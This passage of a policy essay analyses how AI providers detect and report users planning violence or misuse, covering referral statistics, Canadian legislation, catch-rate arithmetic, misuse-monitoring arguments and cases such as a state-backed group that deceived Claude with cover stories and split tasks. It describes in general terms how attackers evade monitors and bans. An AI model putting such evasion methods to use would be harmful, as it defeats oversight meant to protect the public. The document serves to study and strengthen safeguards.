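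Even a complete count would leave a lot of uncertainty, because one attack among 20 accounts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. Choosing the group because it contains a known attacker also makes the rate look too high. A fairer study would take every account that reviewers seriously considered referring in a given period, then find out how many of the users were later violent. Even that study would count some people as harmless because a ban, a relative or the police had stopped them.

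Mint, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes another partly public case, in which a Texas teenager role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. This material seems at least as alarming as what the public knows of the Tumbler Ridge account. Perhaps he was never going to attack anyone, or perhaps he still might, but even very specific material doesn't make an attack certain.

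### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

According to the same investigation, OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. At a meeting in summer 2025, staff from several departments went through about ten cases to decide on the criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

OpenAI now says it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That is a pace of over 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about 1.7-fold between August 2025 and September 2026, so growth explains little of the increase. Looser criteria probably explain more, but better detection, a larger review team or more threats from users could also have contributed. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, since the earlier one came from unnamed sources and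 the new one from the company.

Two hundred referrals a quarter is still a small number, about one for every 6 million weekly users. OpenAI filed an average of about 63,000 child-protection reports a quarter in the first half of 2026, which the law requires, over 300 times the number of referrals.

OpenAI says its law enforcement referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," and links to two news stories as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about an arrest in Brazil. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many involved threats to particular people.

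The Brazilian case illustrates how seriously a referral can affect the user and how much harm it might prevent. Investigators accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

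His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A violent message may look different if the model had just suggested the scene for a story, or if it had tried to talk the user out of a plan and failed. Sending investigators the full conversation would expose more of the user's private life but make a wrongful arrest less likely.

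Two chosen examples can't establish the precision of 200 referrals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, and says it will include relevant data. As Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the error rates of its age prediction. Knowing how many referrals the police investigated, how many they dismissed and how many led to charges would be more useful than knowing only the total. Charges would still be an imperfect measure, because police can prevent an attack without charging anyone and can charge an innocent person.

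### Should providers report more users?

The best argument for wider reporting is that the police may be able to combine a report with information the provider doesn't have. Suppose a provider thinks a user has a 1% chance of being an attacker, and police records show that officers recently removed guns from the user's home. If that history is 50 times as common among attackers as among innocent users who write similar things, the probability rises to about 34%.

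This also suggests that a referral needn't always lead to a visit. If officers first checked their records and visited only when they found something worrying, most innocent users would never know about the report. C1 would be much smaller, and the provider could reasonably use a lower threshold. But the provider can't control what the police do. Some forces may visit without checking first, and some governments may be more interested in critics than in attackers.

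OpenAI has argued that reporting users too readily can do harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced. There was also a public backlash when people learned in 2025 that the company might report their conversations. If users expect a referral whenever they mention violent thoughts, some will stop mentioning them, including people a chatbot might have directed to help. Others may move to a model that nobody monitors. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so it is hard to say how much weight to give them.

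A provider's decision to refer someone also affects how much the police can learn. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company answers a government's request for user data only with valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. Officers who haven't heard from the provider may have no reason to make such a request.

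The case for reporting more than 15 to 30 users a year looks strong. Employees who had read the conversations thought the company was reporting too few, and at least one case they worried about ended in a massacre. That doesn't mean providers should report everyone who writes something disturbing. Bruno argues that such a rule would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. In the earlier example, if a provider referred all of the roughly 11,000 users whose flags reviewers upheld, more than 99% of the reports would concern innocent people.

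We can't judge whether 800 referrals a year is too many or too few without knowing their outcomes, because the same number could do more harm than good or save many lives. Suppose ten of the 200 referrals in a quarter concerned people who would really have attacked. Under the table's assumptions, the referrals would avert 3 million units of harm and cause 9.5 million. If there were 50 such people, the referrals would avert 15 million units and cause 7.5 million.

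### Would the law require a report?

Canada has considered new rules since the shooting, but as of December 2026 it had not legally required AI providers to report threats of violence. Its main proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that in early December a House of Commons committee had almost finished hearing witnesses and expected to consider amendments in the new year. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) notes that the bill must then pass the remaining stages in the House and the Senate.

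The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would require chatbot providers to reduce the risk of harmful output and to have emergency measures for crises. If a user expressed a wish to harm someone, for example, the provider would have to direct the user to human support. The bill wouldn't require the provider to call the police.

British Columbia wants the bill to go further. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill lacked a "clear national reporting threshold" for credible threats, according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026). Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible, called a duty to inform the authorities a different step. He said OpenAI already had a reporting protocol and had made an "egregious human error".

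Miller's explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how to apply the protocol, and the company later changed its criteria, which suggests that the criteria were part of the problem. A national threshold would give every provider the same standard, but legislators would face the same difficulty as OpenAI, since reviewers can't tell from a phrase such as "credible threat" whether a probability of 1% is enough or whether it must be 50%.

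A duty to report could also encourage providers to over-report. Suppose a report takes staff time worth 100 units, and failing to report an attacker brings a penalty worth 100,000. A provider that considered only its own losses would report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. The threshold in the table was 14% because it included the harm to innocent users. Complaints about Meta's tips suggest that child-protection reporting may already have this problem. A law could reduce the incentive by protecting providers that decide reasonably and record their reasons.

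Sharma has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and their staff are more clearly accountable. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks no change is needed. He expects Bill C-34 to make such cases easier to argue in court because it would set out what AI companies have to do, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

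The bill could still affect referrals indirectly. Its new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Providers would also have to describe any protocol for telling the police about serious risks and disclose how often they use it. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the penalties for breaking the rules at up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and higher for offences that go to court.

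Regular figures from every large provider would be better than a single total in a company announcement. But a count of referrals leaves out users a provider considered reporting but didn't, such as the Texas teenager. Parliament could add the number of such users to the required disclosures, along with what the police found when they followed up the referrals.

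## What share of serious attackers is likely to be caught

Several steps must succeed before a provider can ban or report an attacker. If any one of them fails, the attacker escapes.

### Multiplying the steps

A provider catches an attacker only if all of the following happen:

- The attacker uses a model that a provider monitors.
- The attacker's exchanges contain recognisable traces of the plan.
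- The provider's software flags an exchange or the account.
- A reviewer reads the flagged material.
- The reviewer, and anyone else who decides the case, judges it correctly.
- The provider acts while there is still time to prevent the attack.

The share of attackers caught is the product of six probabilities:

share caught = monitored × traces × flagged × reviewed × judged × in time

Suppose every attacker uses a monitored model and each of the other five steps succeeds 80% of the time. Because all five must succeed, the provider catches only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attackers. If only 70% of attackers use a monitored model, the share falls to about 23%.

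The 90% detection rate in the billion-user example covered only the chance that an attacker leaves traces and is flagged. It didn't account for attackers who use other models or for anything that can go wrong after a flag.

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the attacker having passed all the earlier steps. This matters because some attackers are easier to catch than others. Suppose half of attackers are careless and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half are careful and pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% of attackers pass both steps, because most of those who pass the first are careless and will probably pass the second.

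Because the success rates of the steps multiply, a very weak step limits the share of attackers caught. If the provider judges only 10% of attackers correctly, it can't catch more than 10% of them, however good its software is. Doubling that rate would double the number caught, while perfecting a step that already works 80% of the time would raise the number by only a quarter.

Catching an attacker in time doesn't always prevent the attack. In the earlier illustration, a referral had a 30% chance of preventing an attack. If the provider caught 33% of attackers and referred them all, it would prevent about 10% of the attacks.

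### Three kinds of attacker

Nobody has measured most of these probabilities for serious attackers, so the ranges in the table below are illustrative guesses. The last row multiplies all the low values together and all the high values together, which makes its ranges wide.

| Step | Careless and talkative | Competent, many queries | Careful, few queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a monitored model | 80–95% | 50–80% | 20–60% |
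| Leaves recognisable traces | 80–95% | 50–80% | 5–30% |
| Software flags them | 70–95% | 60–90% | 10–50% |
| Reviewer reads the case | 80–95% | 70–90% | 50–80% |
| Provider judges it correctly | 50–80% | 40–70% | 20–50% |
| Provider acts in time | 60–90% | 50–80% | 20–50% |
| Caught | 11–59% | 2–29% | under 2% |

Careless attackers use the most familiar chatbot and describe what they want to do. Software should flag most of them and rank their cases high enough for someone to read. Judging whether they are serious is harder, because people who write fiction or vent anger can sound the same. OpenAI's software and reviewers both flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, but the company decided against a referral.

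Competent attackers with a large project need a lot of help, so they leave a long record. But they know providers look for misuse, and they may have a believable professional reason for their questions. A reviewer could read the whole account and still conclude that it belongs to a legitimate specialist.

Careful attackers do most of their preparation elsewhere and ask a model only a few ordinary questions. Detection software has little to flag, and a reviewer who read the conversations would usually be right to dismiss them, because nearly everyone who asks such questions is innocent. Brief use also gives the provider less time to act.

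The overall catch rate depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose that out of 100 attackers, 50 are careless, 30 are competent and 20 are careful, and the provider catches 35%, 15% and 1% of them respectively. It catches about 22 in total. But if a competent attacker would do five times as much harm as a careless one, and a careful attacker 20 times as much, those 22 would have done only about 7% of the total harm. These weights are also guesses, and a careless attacker can kill many people. Still, a provider that reports only an overall rate could look better than it deserves if it mostly catches the least dangerous attackers.

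### How many questions an attack takes

The best reason to expect a higher rate is that some attackers would need a model's help many times. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes a small group, without top experts, that wants to make a biological weapon and keeps getting stuck, so it would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. Redwood assumes this would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. The provider has to recognise only one to ban the group and report it.

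If the provider has a probability r of catching each query, and the queries are independent, its chance of catching an attacker who makes n queries is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Chance of catching each query | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The provider has a 95% chance of catching an attacker after about 3 ÷ r harmful queries, where r is the chance of catching each one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A monitor that misses 99 of every 100 harmful queries would therefore catch 95% of attackers who needed 300 such queries.

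Redwood also gives reasons why even a skilled attacker would struggle to push r close to zero. The provider would use several different monitors, some of which would see only part of an exchange or a reworded version of it. An attacker would have to fool all of them as well as the model that answers. People usually find weaknesses in such systems by trial and error, but here a failed attempt could lead to a ban or a criminal investigation, and identity checks would make it hard to start again. Reviewers could also read a few randomly chosen queries from every user and might notice an attacker the monitors missed.

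Redwood's argument about large-scale cybercrime doesn't depend on catching nearly every offender. Thousands of people already work as hackers, so Redwood expects models to do harm mainly by making hacking cheaper. It suggests that a provider might keep the damage below $100 million even while letting through as many as 100,000 criminal queries.

The value of r has to account for reviewers' judgement as well as the software's flags. If the software sends 5% of an attacker's queries to reviewers, and they recognise the danger in one of every five they read, r is 1%. The chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries is then 63%, compared with 99.4% if reviewers recognised the danger in every query they read.

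### Why one miss makes another more likely

The formula assumes that each query gives the provider an independent chance to catch the attacker, but an attacker tends to reuse the same approach. If a cover story gets past a monitor once, it will probably do so again, so a hundred queries that rely on that story may give the provider little more chance of catching the attacker than one would.

Differences between attackers have a similar effect. In the earlier example where only one attacker in ten was careless, the provider caught about 10% of attackers, instead of the 99.4% implied by the average detection chance of 5% per query. This variation always lowers the share caught below the figure calculated from the average, because the extra chances of detection fall on attackers the provider would have caught anyway.

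Providers mostly estimate r, the share of serious attackers they catch, from red-teaming. This may overestimate r, because real attackers ask for forbidden material less often than testers do. But paid testers are often more skilled than the average attacker and don't risk prison, so red-teaming could also underestimate r. Even an accurate estimate can become outdated when people discover and share a new attack method.

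Some attacks may also need much less help. Redwood acknowledges that one to 30 queries could be dangerous if the model occasionally gave extremely good answers, though it doubts this would help much with bioterrorism. At r = 5%, the provider would have a 5% chance of catching someone who made one query and a 79% chance of catching someone who made 30.

Attackers could need fewer queries as models improve. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weaker models over several weeks while planning work on avian influenza. Another user had the stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The tasks were different, and Anthropic doesn't claim that either scientist intended harm, so the comparison is only weak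 evidence about what attackers could do. A provider can also monitor the many intermediate steps an AI agent produces while it works, even if the user types very little.

None of this helps with a model that nobody monitors. Redwood states that its approach does not protect against the misuse of open models, which would require other measures. If half of careful attackers used such models, a provider could catch at most half of all careful attackers, however much it improved its classifiers.

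### Counting delay as well as capture

A provider can reduce the danger from attackers without catching them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, modelled how much time an attacker loses to safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Theirs concerns novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

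They calculate the expected yearly harm as:

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The provider calculates this harm for a world without its model and for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the harm the model adds.

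Safeguards enter the calculation by making the same progress take longer. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, n requests normally take n ÷ Q days. If getting around the safeguards takes another E(n) days, then:

p with safeguards (n ÷ Q + E(n)) = p without safeguards (n ÷ Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and would ask for ten a day, which would take 20 days without safeguards. Getting around the model's refusals adds 30 days, and two bans add ten days each, for a total of 70. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 70, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 200 answers by 80%. The provider may not have recognized that any of the people who gave up were serious attackers.

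Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the effect of bans separately. If a provider kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results would vary more. In the main test, the provider therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. It decides how large the penalty should be by having a separate team try to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

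The penalty may be small for an organised group. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries it doesn't serve. The operator regained access within days. If each ban in the example delayed the attacker by two days instead of ten, the total would fall from 70 days to 54. But the platform's operator was much better equipped than the novices in the model, and someone who has to pass a strict identity check might lose far more time.

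Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a method that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. A provider that fixed the problem within a month would stay below the limit. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain settings, and acknowledge that such a safety case is hard to make if an attack needs only a few requests or can happen quickly.

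This approach seems better than a detection rate for judging bans, since a ban that delays an attacker by a month has some value even if the attacker returns. It is less suited to referrals, because the formula has no separate term for an arrest.

### Attackers the providers caught

Real cases can test some of these arguments. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

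The group had Claude carry out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless on their own. This repeatedly deceived the model, which fits the argument about correlated misses. But the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which supports Redwood's point about volume. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several a second. Someone planning a shooting is unlikely to use a model so conspicuously.

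Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It says the deception worked for long enough to launch the campaign, but not how long the campaign had been running before detection. Anthropic caught the group too late to prevent every break-in, so whether it succeeded at the last step depends on whether we count campaigns or targets.

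Anthropic also acted late in a weapons case from its 2026 report. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket before Anthropic banned its accounts. The test apparently failed. By then the group had also built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

OpenAI's published cases are mostly scams and influence operations, and its own software did not find all of them unaided. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating one Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. Such a tip can reveal accounts that a provider's classifiers missed. Cooperation between companies also helps because, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), these groups rarely limit themselves to one platform and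 may use several AI models.

### Attackers whose AI use emerged later

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), he looked for information about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

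Tom's Hardware reports that the Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect asked ChatGPT his questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion. According to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

A provider would have had little chance of stopping him. A hunter or someone planning a party might ask some of his questions, though the questions look more suspicious together. Even if software had flagged the conversation immediately, reviewers would have had only days to read it, decide that he was dangerous and reach the police. The 20-day backlog in the earlier staffing example would have made this impossible.

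The Palm Springs case left much more time to act. On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in the Californian city and died in the explosion. In January he had asked an AI chat application about explosives and how to create the most powerful blast, according to a federal complaint described in iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility*. If the provider had flagged that conversation and recognised the danger, it would have had nearly four months to intervene.

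The conversation was only part of the evidence. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* announced the arrest of Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with a chemical used to make explosives. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the alleged shipments came to about 270 pounds, and Park spent two weeks with Bartkus starting in late January. The chat and the shipments might each look innocent to an AI provider or chemical seller who wouldn't normally know about the other, but police who knew about both would have had good reason to investigate.

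### Why these cases don't give a rate

Known cases overstate the share of attackers whom providers catch if some attackers' use of a chatbot is never discovered. Suppose providers catch ten attackers in a year, and police discover five others who used a chatbot. The providers caught 67% of the 15 known attackers. But if another 85 attackers used a chatbot without anyone discovering it, the providers caught only 10% of the total.

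Many attackers could be missing from both groups. Some give up or fail before anyone notices them. Others carry out an attack, but investigators never find the relevant conversations, perhaps because the attacker deleted them or nobody examined the right device. Investigators who do find the conversations may not make them public.

The providers' cases also include people who might never have attacked anyone, so a provider can overcount the serious attackers it has caught, as well as fail to notice the ones it has missed.

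Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel activity it found, and says they aren't typical misuse. It argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, since capable ones can make their work look legitimate. If so, it is hard to infer what undetected users are like from the ones who are easiest to recognise.

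Larger counts also don't show what share of attackers was caught. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. One group may have controlled several of the 832.

A better estimate would start with attackers identified without the provider's help. Police could record whether each person they arrested for planning a serious attack had used an AI model, and ask the provider whether it had flagged that person before the arrest. If 25 such people had used a monitored model and the provider had flagged ten, the flagging rate in this group would be 40%. The police would have to leave out anyone they found through a provider's referral, since the provider would already have flagged those people.

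This would still leave out attackers the police never identify, who may also be harder for providers to detect. With only 25 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 61%. But the estimate would at least have a known denominator, and it would improve as cases accumulated.

### Deterrence and later investigations

A detection rate leaves out attackers who change their plans because they expect to be monitored. Suppose 100 attackers would use a provider's model, and the provider would catch 30 of them. After the provider publicises its monitoring, 40 of the more careful attackers stay away, including two it would have caught. It catches 28 of the remaining 60. The detection rate among attackers who use the model rises from 30% to 47%, while the share of all 100 attackers caught falls from 30% to 28%.

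Neither figure measures whether the public is safer. If the 40 gave up, the monitoring did far more good than the 28 captures suggest. If they moved to an equally capable model without monitoring, the monitoring did almost nothing to stop them and resulted in two fewer captures. This is called displacement, and it probably explains some of the apparent deterrence.

Pushing an attacker to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less useful. In the avian influenza case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But the virologists' platform from the same report used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The benefit therefore depends on what other companies offer, and it shrinks as unmonitored models improve.

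Stored records can also help investigators after an attack. They might reveal any accomplices, what other targets the attacker considered and when the planning began. In the Palm Springs case, the complaint places Bartkus's questions about explosives three days before Park's visit, which helped prosecutors set out the sequence of events. A record like this would count as a failure in a detection rate because it didn't stop the bombing. But it could help the police find someone who was preparing to help with another bombing.

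Investigators don't always need the provider's copy of a conversation, since another may remain on the attacker's phone or computer. The provider's records are most useful when the attacker has destroyed the device or deleted the history. Keeping these records also reduces the privacy of everyone else whose conversations are stored, most of whom will never be part of an investigation.

### Testing the whole system with planted accounts

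A provider could measure much of the detection rate by creating accounts for invented attackers and seeing how many it catches. This tests more than adding invented cases to the reviewers' queue does, because the software has to flag a planted account before reviewers see it. Redwood's proposed test is similar, but its red teams try to get 50 answers without being caught. A planted account could instead behave like a particular kind of attacker for several weeks, with ordinary messages mixed in.

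The people who write the planted accounts should work separately from those who build the classifiers, and reviewers should know that tests occur but not which accounts are tests. Otherwise, they might recognise the tests or take more care than usual. One senior employee would keep the list of planted accounts and stop each test before anyone contacted the police.

Suppose the provider plants 300 accounts that contain traces a well-informed reviewer could recognise.

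| Stage reached | Accounts | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 300 | – |
| Flagged by software | 240 | 80% |
| Read by a reviewer | 200 | 83% |
| Judged correctly | 110 | 55% |
| Action ordered in time | 100 | 91% |

The provider catches a third of the test accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 39%. Reviewers and decision-makers miss 90 accounts, more than any other stage, so improving their judgement would help more than improving the classifier. If each account took 20 hours to write and run, the test would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time employees.

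The provider should report the results separately for each kind of attacker. If it caught none of 30 careful attackers, it could be 95% confident only that it catches less than about 10% of such attackers. A single average that also included 270 careless attackers would hide this weakness.

The provider could also use planted accounts to test how it treats innocent people. It could run accounts for an invented virologist, a crime novelist and an angry teenager with no plan through the same process. If the system caught every invented attacker but also recommended referring every novelist, its detection rate would make it look much better than it was.

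The results would depend on how closely the invented attackers resemble real ones. Writers who have read about past attacks may base the accounts on them, while the next attacker does something different. If language models write the accounts, the software may learn to recognise the models' style, just as the hijacked-agent detector relied on quirks in its artificial data. Accounts that all come from the same office or payment card would also be too easy to link. The provider must prevent its testers from obtaining dangerous instructions, but replacing those instructions with harmless answers may make the rest of the conversation less realistic.

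Real conversations could correct some of these faults. With legal permission, a provider could insert the exchanges that investigators recovered after an attack into a test account, keeping the original timing, and see whether its current system would catch the attacker. It would have to exclude any conversation it had used to train its classifiers. There are few such cases, but they would show how real attackers write and how often their messages contain anything recognisable.

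A company cannot learn from internal tests how many attackers use its model. If a provider caught a third of its planted accounts, and only half of real attackers used monitored models and left recognisable traces, that would correspond to catching about 17% of all attackers. This assumes the planted accounts were as hard to catch as real ones. An outside body could make the result more trustworthy by writing the accounts itself and running the same test on several providers.
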